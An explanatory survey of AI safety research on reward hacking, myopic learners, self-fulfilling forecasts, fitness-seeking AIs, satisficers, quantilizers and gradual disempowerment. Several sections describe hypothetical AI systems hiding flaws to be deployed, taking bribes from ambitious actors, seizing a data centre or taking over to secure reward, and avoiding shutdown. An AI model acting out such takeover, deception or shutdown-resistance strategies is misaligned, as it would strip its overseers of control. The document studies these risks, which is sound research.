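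Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with approval from simple models that learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. It was trained for only 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original work. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

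Farquhar and colleagues also offer no guarantee. An agent that looks a few steps ahead can find the first part of a longer hack by chance if that part earns a high reward by itself. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks. MONA removes an incentive that training would otherwise create, but a model may also have acquired goals in other ways.

### Learners that change their own data

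Even a discount factor of 0 doesn't always make a learner ignore the future. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that change the data they later receive. A news site, for example, can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Driving readers away improves only later predictions, so a learner that optimises each prediction separately should have no incentive to do it.

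In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous choice. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward but takes a whole point off the next one. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, and always defecting earns −0.5. An agent that cares only about the current reward should still defect every time, and agents trained with a basic algorithm did.

The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. Learners that cooperated benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they tended to score well and be copied. In large populations, cooperation often became the norm, even though each learner still learned only from its current reward.

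Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed the test without any such selection. In three of five runs with a discount factor of 0, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly received 0 for cooperating after cooperation and −0.5 for defecting after defection. It therefore estimated a higher value for cooperating, although the benefit came from its previous action.

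*Non-myopia stories*, an online post, describes a similar effect with 100 stamp-collecting systems. Training adjusts each system every ten days, and every 50 days the 50 best replace the 50 worst. Training favours collecting stamps now, but replacement favours whatever yields the most stamps overall. A company that trained every version of a product on immediate clicks, but kept whichever version had done best over a year, would be making much the same long-term selection by hand.

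Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Seeing an article on a topic increased a simulated reader's interest in it, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed the readers' interests faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience had usually narrowed to a single type of reader. Because the researchers had built the simulation so that recommendations changed the audience, this also happened without population-based training, but more slowly.

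In these experiments, learners acquired a habit of giving up a little reward now for more later. They did not acquire broad goals, and the game contained nothing for them to take over. But a developer who relies on myopia for safety can't assume that setting the discount factor to 0 will make the trained system myopic, because that also depends on the choice of algorithm and how developers select among trained systems.

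### Predictions that bring themselves about

A forecast can affect the event it is about, so a system may have a reason to influence the world even if it cares only about its current answer. People often score forecasters with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting one's true belief. This normally holds only if the forecast does not influence the outcome. Most work on scoring rules makes that assumption, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of it to 1956.

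Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that a bank will fail. Worried depositors withdraw their money, so the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. The outcome counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and the forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between p and the outcome. The expected penalty is then:

0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²

A forecast of 50 per cent would be accurate, but its expected penalty of 0.25 is the highest of any forecast. Announcing that the bank is certain to fail makes failure 90 per cent likely and reduces the expected penalty to 0.1. Announcing that it is certain to survive gives the same expected penalty, so the scoring rule gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the announcement that saves the bank.

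*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a fixed point as a forecast that matches the forecaster's beliefs once it has been made, as the 50 per cent forecast does. The paper shows that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. If the forecast's influence is limited, scoring rules for questions with two possible outcomes can bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as desired, but the paper proves that this is impossible for questions with more than two. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules for two-outcome questions that avoids this.

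A forecaster of this kind needs no plan that extends beyond one answer. It could still do serious harm if many people acted on its forecasts, and some of that harm, such as a bank failure, can outlast the period the forecaster optimises for. How a forecaster would come to behave this way is less clear. A program that learned only from old records, which its own forecasts had not affected, would have no experience of influencing events. It would have to learn from live forecasts or work out for itself that its forecasts can change what happens.

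The example only weakly supports the convergence claim. Forecasters of many different things would all gain from making their subject more predictable, but very different outcomes can be equally predictable. For example, a bank's future is as easy to predict when it is almost certain to survive as when it is almost certain to fail.

### Systems that pursue reward itself

The learners in these experiments had habits that training reinforced. A more capable system might instead understand that it is in training and try to do well. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls any system a fitness-seeker if it aims at reward, at reinforcement of its actions, or at being deployed. Redwood Research considers such systems plausible because their goals are simple, apply across all of training and don't depend on any further purpose.

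The best-known kind is a reward-seeker, which wants a high reward for its current episode. An episode is the set of actions that share a reward, which may not match a single conversation. If developers reward a system separately for checking its own work, the checking is a separate episode, while several conversations that contribute to one shared reward are all part of the same episode.

Whether a system could gain reward by taking over depends largely on how long it believes its episode to be, and developers may not know this. A system rewarded after building one training exercise probably has no time to disempower anyone first. If it regards its whole deployment as one episode, takeover becomes a much more plausible way to secure a high reward.

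Redwood Research suggests that a system that cares only about the return on its current action (the discounted rewards that follow it) might be safer. If the episode has a single reward at the end, every action has the same return, and the system ordinarily behaves like a reward-seeker. It would behave differently if some of its actions gained control of the reward.

A takeover would almost certainly require many actions, and the system would choose each one only for that action's own return. Rewarding the earlier actions that had helped would not increase the return of the action that finally seized the reward system. If the system foresaw this, it would have no reason to choose earlier actions that helped. But Redwood Research calls this argument fragile. Rewarding the earlier actions would require almost no sacrifice, so even a slight tendency to honour such bargains might be enough.

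Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists lack of ambition, selfishness and noticeability as features that make a fitness-seeker safer than a system that wants control of the world for its own long-term ends. People can often give a fitness-seeker nearly everything it wants using few resources, so it has little to gain from power. Different copies don't share a goal, so one reward-seeker would report another if that earned it a reward. A system that cares only about the current episode also can't wait for a better opportunity, so it will probably misbehave early, while it is still weak enough for people to notice and respond.

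Early detection offers less protection than it seems to. An unambitious system has little reason to attempt a takeover until it is very likely to succeed, so people will probably see petty cheating first rather than failed takeovers. The cheating may never look serious enough to make developers stop. Developers in a race may use a system they know is flawed, or train away the visible signs without removing the cause. Some fitness-seekers are also hard to notice, because a system that seeks deployment has a reason to hide anything that might prevent its deployment.

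### Recruitment by someone more ambitious

A system that is easy to satisfy is also easy to bribe. Redwood Research describes how a person or another AI with larger ambitions could promise a fitness-seeker a high reward for its help. The promise would be credible if the ambitious party seemed able to take over, because keeping it would then require almost no sacrifice. A single copy that had acquired an ambitious goal might recruit many others in this way, even though they cared only about their own rewards. Their selfishness makes them less likely to cooperate spontaneously, but it gives them no reason to refuse a bribe.

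A fitness-seeker might help someone gain power even without an offer, because it expects whoever ends up in power to reward those who helped. Redwood Research considers this plausible but quite uncertain.

A promise of delayed reward could influence some short-horizon systems but not others. A system that cares only about the reward for its current episode may not care when that reward arrives, so a promise to change its recorded score in five years could influence it now. The same promise would not influence a system that cares only about the next hour. Limiting a system's concern to a short period of calendar time therefore protects against some bribes that limiting it to one episode does not.

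In this scenario, most of the systems that cause the catastrophe have no far-reaching goals. The catastrophe still depends on someone who has such goals, who could be a human, unless the systems merely imagine a future ruler. Confirming that a particular system has no ambitions of its own therefore isn't enough to show that it won't contribute to a takeover.

### Taking control to secure a reward

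A sufficiently capable fitness-seeker might also take over without an ambitious partner. Even if it already received everything it wanted, it could depend on people to keep providing it, and they might change the reward or interrupt the episode. Redwood Research argues that taking control and preventing interference may eventually become more reliable than cooperating, and calls this outcome enforcement.

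Such a system has little to gain from a takeover, so it would need very good odds to attempt one. Suppose it wants one fixed reward, has a 99 per cent chance of receiving it if it cooperates, and gets nothing if a takeover fails. A takeover is then worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 99 per cent. A system that wanted 100 times its present reward would accept odds of about one in 100. Lack of ambition therefore delays the danger until a system is overwhelmingly capable, but doesn't remove it, since a system 99.9 per cent sure of success would prefer to take over. If the system were also somewhat reluctant to harm people, an advantage of less than one percentage point might not be enough.

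The takeover would also have to fit within the system's horizon. Redwood Research shares some of the doubt that seeking reward in one episode would directly motivate a system to take over the world. A system that could guarantee its reward by altering one file would not need to control a country. The argument for expecting a takeover is stronger for systems that care about reward over a longer period, or that expect people to react to the altered file before the reward is final.

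The convergence claim requires many different objectives to lead to the same disaster. Outcome enforcement comes closer to this than self-fulfilling predictions do, because systems with many different short-term objectives might all have an incentive to stop people from interfering before the reward arrived. These systems would have to plan, but not far ahead. They would mainly need to be able to take control quickly.

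### Short purposes and permanent power

A short-sighted system gains little from permanent control, but it can cause a permanent loss without aiming for one. It might kill people, for example, if that were the quickest way to stop them from interfering for the next hour. Destroying the only means of shutting the system down could also be permanent if people couldn't rebuild it.

A goal that covers only the next hour rules out slow paths to permanent control, such as spending ten years infiltrating a government. Once the hour is over, the system has no motive to keep what it took. If people are still alive and able to act, they may be able to take back control.

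Regaining control would be harder if other short-sighted systems followed. Suppose one copy of a system seizes a data centre to secure its reward, and the next copy starts work there an hour later. The new copy needn't care about its predecessor's aims, but it has its own reward to protect, and it already holds the data centre. Keeping control is easier than gaining it, so k in the threshold calculation may now be close to zero. If this repeats with later copies, control can pass from one to the next indefinitely, although none cares about anything beyond its own hour.

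## Optimisers that stop short of the maximum

Most proofs that a wrong objective leads to catastrophe assume a system that fully maximises the objective. A bounded optimiser stops earlier, either by design or because it can't go further. If catastrophe required full maximisation, a developer could make even a far-sighted planner safe by making it stop early. Stopping early often helps, but how much depends on what the system does instead of maximising.

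### Accepting anything good enough

A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set threshold. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagines one that values paperclips and has a threshold of nine. It meets this threshold once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten, since the expected number is then nine. It then has no reason to turn more of the world into paperclips or to keep counting the ones it has. A system that maximised a capped objective would keep counting, because another check always makes success slightly more certain.

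The threshold excludes only plans that achieve too little, so an extreme plan like seizing a steelworks passes, just as buying a box of paperclips does. One reader of Armstrong's post described a gamble with one chance in 10^100 of producing 10^101 paperclips, which also passes because the expected number is ten. The satisficer's safety therefore depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. If it considers ordinary plans first and takes the first that passes, it will probably buy the box. If it picks at random from all acceptable plans, the result depends on how many of them are destructive.

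Kwa and colleagues note that their model of selection above a threshold could describe a satisficer that picks at random from the options above that threshold. The theorems about heavy tails then apply to it, so raising the threshold can eventually make its choices no better than picking at random from all the options.

Armstrong worries mainly that a satisficer able to rewrite itself could easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, so it serves the objective at least as well as a satisficer would, unless others penalise maximisers. Rewriting itself can also be simpler for the satisficer than carrying out a complicated plan of its own. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their programming includes a very good ban on becoming maximisers.

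The argument shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, not that the satisficer would become one. Another reader gave a case where it would have to. A satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, it can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. A satisficer that wins will take the nine, which meets its threshold, so its expected total before the toss is only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the nine and get ten, which raises the expected total to nine, so the satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself.

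Armstrong accepts that a satisficer that chose its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine, and would then behave like a maximiser in this game without rewriting itself. Either way, the pressure to maximise comes from the threshold, since nine is the most that anyone can expect to win. Satisficing becomes more like maximising as the threshold rises. With a threshold of 8.5, the satisficer could take the first prize and leave itself unchanged.

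A satisficer with a modest threshold still poses some risk. It might build a maximiser to do its work, and the maximiser might carry on after the satisficer had met its threshold. If the maximiser's objective had no deadline, a system without long-term goals would have created one with a long goal horizon. However, one reader suggested that a satisficer might make small requests that people would probably grant, rather than try to take over the world, because a takeover attempt would provoke opposition. Satisficing weakens the motive for seeking power, but a satisficer could still choose a plan that involves seeking it.

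### Sampling from ordinary actions

A designer can fill this gap by making the system favour ordinary actions. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises one such design, the quantilizer, by MIRI's Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and picks one at random in proportion to γ. With q = 0.01, it samples from the top 1 per cent of ordinary behaviour.

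This puts a limit on harm even if the utility function is badly wrong. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the base probability and scales up the rest to make a total of 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Here Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Let h(a) be the harm the action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

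expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. MIRI adds that, among strategies that keep expected harm this low, quantilization best achieves the stated objective.

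How much protection the bound gives depends on the base distribution. In the railway example of Cross and colleagues, the agent wrongly gives its highest rating to the one switch setting that causes a collision. If the base distribution makes all four settings equally likely, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 always chooses the collision. If the base distribution instead copies human signallers, who choose that setting once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it once in 10,000 decisions.

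Small risks add up when a system acts many times. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one collision is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 per cent

The human signallers would have about a 1 per cent chance of causing a collision over the same number of decisions. With these numbers, the upper bound on the quantilizer's risk is 63 per cent, and it reaches that bound because it ranks the collision first. Most flawed objectives would do less harm. Setting q at 0.5 would reduce the risk to about 2 per cent, but the system would perform little better than an average signaller.

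For a far-sighted system, a quantilizer's protection depends on applying its limit to whole plans rather than to each step. Suppose a takeover takes 20 unusual steps, and an ordinary person in the same position would take each one 1% of the time. The base distribution would then produce the whole sequence with probability 10^−40. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chose each step separately could complete the sequence with certainty, if each step scored highest on its objective because of what it made possible later. If it instead chose a complete 20-step plan at the start, the probability would be at most 10^−38. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

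Quantilizers handle delegation better than satisficers do. If one ordinary action in a billion builds and releases a maximiser, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does this at most once in ten million actions, however useful the maximiser would be. The same reasoning applies to seizing resources. MIRI also describes a variant with targeted impact, which limits the system's effects only within a chosen domain and so gives up less of the benefit of maximising.

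In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Best-of-n sampling is a rough substitute that already exists. It makes no answer more than n times as likely as the base model does, so it obeys a similar bound. With n = 100, its expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base model. But Gao and colleagues, who used best-of-n sampling to show that over-optimisation makes answers worse, went up to n = 60,000, where the bound is far too loose to be reassuring.

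Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers for another reason. They expect these designs to be easier to redirect once people discover an error in the objective, whereas a maximiser might try to get round the correction. This is plausible if resisting correction is unusual under the base distribution. But people often resist being replaced or overruled, so a base distribution copied from human behaviour might include a lot of resistance.

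### Staying close to a base model

Many developers already hold training close to a base model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a language model on a reward learned from human judgements, but subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

expected reward − β × (KL divergence from the base model)

A larger penalty weight β keeps the trained model closer to the base model. Kwa and colleagues asked whether the penalty protects against errors in the reward. It does if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is light-tailed with no upper limit. Under these conditions, reducing β enough makes the true value of the optimal policy as high as one likes.

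With heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an enormous average reward while diverging very little from the base model. Suppose that one in a trillion of the base model's answers earns a reward of about a million by exploiting an error. If training raises the frequency of such answers to one in 100,000, they add about ten points to the average reward. The divergence is only about 0.00015 nats (a nat is a unit of information like the bit, but based on natural logarithms). If the answers are instead worth a billion each, and training raises their frequency from one in 10^18 to one in 100 million, the gain is the same but the divergence is nearly 700 times smaller.

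Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic because it brings no gain over the base model, not because it involves extinction or lost control. The model in the example gives its usual answers 99,999 times out of 100,000 and a strange one otherwise. Its developers have wasted their training, but they still have roughly the model they started with. The theorem doesn't establish whether the strange answers are nonsense or dangerous.

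The theorem also doesn't show that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might still allow real improvement. They are more worried about a fixed limit on divergence. Once the average reward is already high, a model can often gain more by making its rare hacks more extreme and letting its other answers get worse. A bounded or light-tailed reward would prevent the problem.

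This trick would achieve little against one reward model that Kwa and colleagues tested. The best text their search found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and a normal language model would almost never write it. Producing it 1 per cent of the time would add more than 13 nats of divergence but raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They nevertheless conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training with flawed rewards has worked so far.

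The penalty also protects less well against rare disasters than the quantilizer's bound, because it limits the average change in behaviour rather than the change in any one action's probability. If the base model chooses an action once in a billion times, training with a limit of 0.1 nats could raise that action's probability to about 0.7 per cent, nearly seven million times the original. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may diverge from its base distribution by as much as 4.6 nats, but it can't make the action more than 100 times as likely.

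### A little optimisation of a weak proxy

Limiting a system's capability is another way to keep it from reaching the maximum. Marklund and colleagues' first two theorems concern very capable agents. In a third, they prove that a little optimisation can help even when the proxy contains almost no information about what people want. They call this Goldilocks' law.

The agent starts by picking at random among the best uninformed policies, which perform at the contemporary value. It then shifts towards policies with higher proxy scores, but incurs a penalty for moving away from the starting mix. A number λ, the optimisation pressure, sets the weight of the score relative to the penalty. At λ = 0 the agent doesn't optimise, and as λ grows it concentrates on the starting policies with the highest scores. The theorem is that, for any limit on the number of bits, some proxy within that limit and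 some λ above zero together beat the contemporary value. The only other condition is that some starting policies may turn out better than others.

The proof builds the proxy by taking a small fraction η of the true reward and adding independent random noise. As λ rises from zero, the true value starts to increase at a rate of:

η × (expected variance of the true value among the starting policies)

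Suppose one starting policy is worth 0.6 and another 0.4, and nobody knows in advance which is which. The variance of their values is 0.01. If η is 0.1, the true value rises from 0.5 at a rate of 0.001 per unit of λ. The noise doesn't reverse the initial gain because, on average, it favours neither policy.

A designer can't use the theorem to choose a safe λ, because it doesn't specify how large λ may be, how much the agent will gain, or where performance begins to fall. It also doesn't apply to a proxy the designer already has. If that proxy tended to rate the worse policy higher, even slight optimisation would do harm. Finding the best λ requires a way to measure the true value. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak in their experiments only because they used a larger reward model in place of human judgement.

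In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a model close to its base or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues think of both as limiting how much the agent learns about its environment, and add that this also limits how useful the agent can be. A company that gained from each small increase in λ would have a reason to keep increasing it, and might discover the safe limit only by exceeding it.

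### Power-seeking without a maximiser

Turner and Tadepalli argued in 2022 that the tendency to seek power doesn't require optimality. They replaced it with a weaker condition, retargetability, which means that changing a system's goal can change what it does. The swapping argument for maximisers still works under this condition, because swapping the rewards for shutdown and another outcome will often change what the system does. Some satisficers and quantilizers meet the condition, as maximisers do.

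Suppose the robot at the fork doesn't discount the future and picks at random among the final states (shutdown and the rooms) whose random reward is at least 0.5. The robot is as likely to pick shutdown as any one room, so it stays on exactly as often as a maximiser would, which is 99 per cent of the time with 99 rooms.

This result depends on the robot treating all final states alike. If it first checked whether shutdown was acceptable, and considered the rooms only if it wasn't, it would shut down half the time, however many rooms there were. A quantilizer whose base distribution chose shutdown 99 per cent of the time would, with q = 0.5, shut down at least 98 per cent of the time under every reward function. With q = 0.01 there is no such guarantee, because the best 1 per cent of the base distribution might consist entirely of staying on. So a system that stops short of the maximum can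 share a maximiser's tendency to avoid shutdown, but a designer can offset this by building in a strong enough preference for a safe default.

Katja Grace gives a different reason for doubt in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Grace argues that a system can push towards a goal without taking every effective opportunity to achieve it, and calls such systems pseudo-agents. All real goal-directed systems are pseudo-agents, since exact maximisation requires impossible amounts of computation. They range from a thermostat to a system that would influence a whole culture or build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

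Weak pseudo-agents make an outcome more likely without looking for new ways to bring it about or changing themselves to pursue it more consistently. Grace imagines a household robot made from a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't discover that locking the family out would keep the house tidier. The robot, at least once built, also falls outside Turner and Tadepalli's argument, because it has no separate goal that anyone could swap for another.

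Grace doubts that commercial pressure favours the most consistent optimisers. Customers want systems that can work out how to achieve an objective, but if strong optimisers tend to go wrong, they will also cause smaller failures that put customers off. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to those who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. The market might therefore favour systems that "behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable" without considering every possible way to do it. Grace accepts that these systems would probably still have more agency than is best for society, because some of the harm would fall on people other than the customers.

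Some researchers argue that a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, and so to become more like a maximiser. Grace replies that the attempt might fail. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it lowers its rating of oranges to match pears, its preferences are still circular. How strongly and how quickly such pressures act on a real system are empirical questions.

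These arguments show that useful systems need not be maximisers, but not that non-maximisers are safe. Grace says that humans already seem enough like maximisers to be alarming. The household robot is comparatively safe because it never searches for unfamiliar plans, whereas coding agents do search for new ways to complete a task. A satisficer that searches as widely as a maximiser lacks the robot's protection, even though it stops sooner.

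### Removing a danger or making it rarer

A quantilizer never takes an action to which its base distribution gives zero probability, because zero divided by q is still zero. Training with a KL penalty has the same property, because the penalty becomes infinite if the model does something the base model never would. Both designs therefore rule out a dangerous action completely only if the base would never take it. Language models normally give every possible text some probability, however small, so using one as the base doesn't completely rule out any text.

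Designers can exclude particular actions in other ways. Railway interlockings, for example, physically prevent signallers from setting conflicting routes, and they would restrict a maximiser just as well unless it found a way to tamper with them. But the designer has to identify the dangerous action first, whereas a quantilizer makes unusual actions rare even if nobody has thought of them.

The more decisions a quantilizer makes, the rarer disasters must be in its base distribution. Suppose copies of a quantilizer with q = 0.01 make a billion decisions in total, and people will accept a 1 per cent risk of disaster across all of them. Each decision may then carry a risk of at most one in 100 billion. To guarantee this, disasters in the base distribution would have to occur no more than once in ten trillion decisions, and nobody could confirm a rate that low by observing ordinary behaviour.

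## Loss of control without any single planner

A quantilizer makes unusual actions rare, which helps little if the danger comes from many systems doing ordinary work well. Several authors argue that people could lose control this way, by handing work over to systems that pursue measurable goals until people can no longer take that work back. This could happen without any AI seeking power or having goals for the distant future. If these authors are right, people can't always correct a failing proxy in time, even when no AI is planning to stop them.

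Four accounts develop this idea. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a society steered by whatever is easy to measure. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines automated companies that outcompete human-run ones. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that lesser harms could weaken society until it collapses. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they depend on people. A classification of AI risks, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents and no single defining event.

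| Account | What the systems optimise | Over what horizon | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Measures such as profit and reported crime | Mostly short, since trial and error needs quick results | People lose real influence over society's course |
| Critch | Production within each company's industry | Long enough to run a business, otherwise unspecified | People die as the resources they need run out |
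| Kasirzadeh | Many things, including the aims of criminals and governments | None in particular | Society collapses and can't recover |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Whatever companies, states and audiences reward | As long as each task needs, though institutions may look further ahead | People can no longer command resources or influence decisions |

### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano argues that trial and error suits "any goal that can be easily measured over short time periods". A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick test reveals the answer. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so society gets much better at reducing reported crime, for example, but only a little better at preventing crime.

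At first the proxies work, and people get richer. Then the systems find ways to raise the measures without providing what the measures stood for. Companies increase profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police systems make people feel safe by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors own more and more on paper, but their advisers only persuade them that their money is having an effect.

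For a while, people spot these tricks, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. As the world grows more complicated, this repair work becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people automate it. They have to judge the automated repairs by something easy to measure, which is itself a flawed proxy. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals oppose any large attempt at reform.

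Most of this requires no foresight from the machines. The early steps need only a program that tests two versions of an advertisement and keeps the more profitable one. But Christiano says that the automated repair systems might optimize their measure over longer timescales, and the opposition to reform may also need more foresight.

In this account, the harm depends on the proxy. Customers are manipulated into losing money, for example, and citizens lose accurate information about crime. These failures all damage people's understanding of their situation, because many of the measures depend on what people believe or report. According to a summary of the online discussion of Christiano's post, people might also see the problem and still not act, because few would consider giving up the technology. Doing so would be like choosing to live as the Amish do, only more extreme.

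*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, an online post, doubts that this scenario is likely enough to worry about. As the post restates it, the argument depends on machine-learning models having a much larger gap between easy and hard goals than people and their institutions do. That seems the right premise to examine, because if AI improved people's long-term judgement as much as it improved advertising, people would be better at repairing proxies just when the proxies needed more repair.

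### Companies that compete on production

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic processes" for processes whose outcomes don't depend on who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't much matter who walks in front.

In his main story, companies adopt software that advises managers and later replaces them. Companies that hold back lose business. The most automated ones increasingly trade with each other in materials, construction and utilities, until their network is self-sufficient. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they have harmed consumers. They also stop using human-run banks, so regulators lose the records they need to follow what is happening. By the time people agree that the companies threaten them, the factories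 are well defended and supply too many basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. In the second variant, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper. Every version ends the same way because competition removes the slower companies, whatever order the changes come in.

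This partly supports the convergence claim. Critch changes who does what, but the companies in his story always roughly maximise production. A company that aimed at something else, such as pleasant working conditions, would fit the story only if competition forced it to produce as fast as its rivals or drove it out of business. Competition therefore makes different objectives lead to the same outcome, and a rule or agreement that weakened competition would also weaken the convergence.

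The last step is the hardest to accept, because an automated company that faithfully served its shareholders could trade as quickly and produce as cheaply as any other, and its shareholders need oxygen. For the companies to destroy what people need, one of two things must go wrong. Their objectives may not match what their owners want, which is plausible in the story because training has tuned them for productive business practices, or the harm may be spread so widely that no owner gains by stopping alone, as with pollution. Governments have some experience with the second problem, but not with companies they can't shut down.

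Critch also tells a faster version, in which automated organisations plant news stories, give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation, and send armed drones to persuade heads of state. These organisations are gaining power on purpose, so this version is poor evidence that catastrophe needs no planner.

His "flash war" scenario is better evidence. Two countries build automatic systems to retaliate against any attack with overwhelming force, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. Neither system plans beyond the next strike or has a goal of surviving. But people had already connected these systems to weapons capable of killing everyone. The scenario therefore shows that extinction doesn't require a long-range AI planner, but not that a misspecified reward would be enough in a system with less dangerous access.

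### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends humanity or its prospects. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. A disturbance in one place grows as it spreads through connected systems, just as a single failed power station can bring down a grid.

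Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake evidence has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Separately, Kasirzadeh describes how government surveillance could escalate, as people resist it and governments respond by watching them more closely.

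The same rate of failure can be harmless or ruinous, depending on how fast people can repair the damage. Suppose a power network has ten spare generators, and two generators break each month. If each repair takes one month, about two generators are out of service at any time. If a shortage of engineers and spare parts stretches each repair to six months, about 12 are out, and the network can no longer meet demand. Somebody who counted only breakdowns would see no warning, because the generators break no more often than before.

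This kind of catastrophe doesn't need a long-range AI planner, but much of it doesn't come from misspecified rewards either. The hackers and surveillance agencies in the scenario get what they want from their systems, so better reward functions wouldn't stop them. The accumulative route is therefore more useful for understanding how fragile society might become than for judging whether proxy failure alone is enough for catastrophe. Its end state is also loosely defined, since a famine and a civil war could both count as collapse. The definition requires the collapse to be irrecoverable, so a separate argument has to show why the survivors couldn't rebuild.

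### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They think institutions' need for people, though less visible, may matter more. Companies need workers, so they pay them wages, and they make what workers want because workers have money to spend. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. States need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies have had limits, because those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them.

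AI that could do all this work would remove these limits one by one. A company that kept people in charge would lose to faster competitors. A government that lived on taxes from automated companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens more easily than states that depend on taxing them. This is evidence about the direction of the effect, but not about how far it would go, because oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries.

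Attempts to repair one institution can weaken people's control over another. Suppose automation eliminates most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to support everyone. People keep their incomes, but they now depend on a government that doesn't need their work, so they can't threaten to strike if it later cuts their payments.

Early experience with automation may also be misleading. The paper presents a simplified model in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Workers would be losing their bargaining power just as their wages were highest.

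The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but have less and less of the total influence. Suppose people direct 90 per cent of an economy's spending and AI systems direct 10 per cent. If the spending people direct grows by 3 per cent a year and the spending AI systems direct grows by 20 per cent, after 30 years people are spending 2.4 times as much as before, but their share has fallen to about 8 per cent. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, for example because automated industries outbid them for land and energy.

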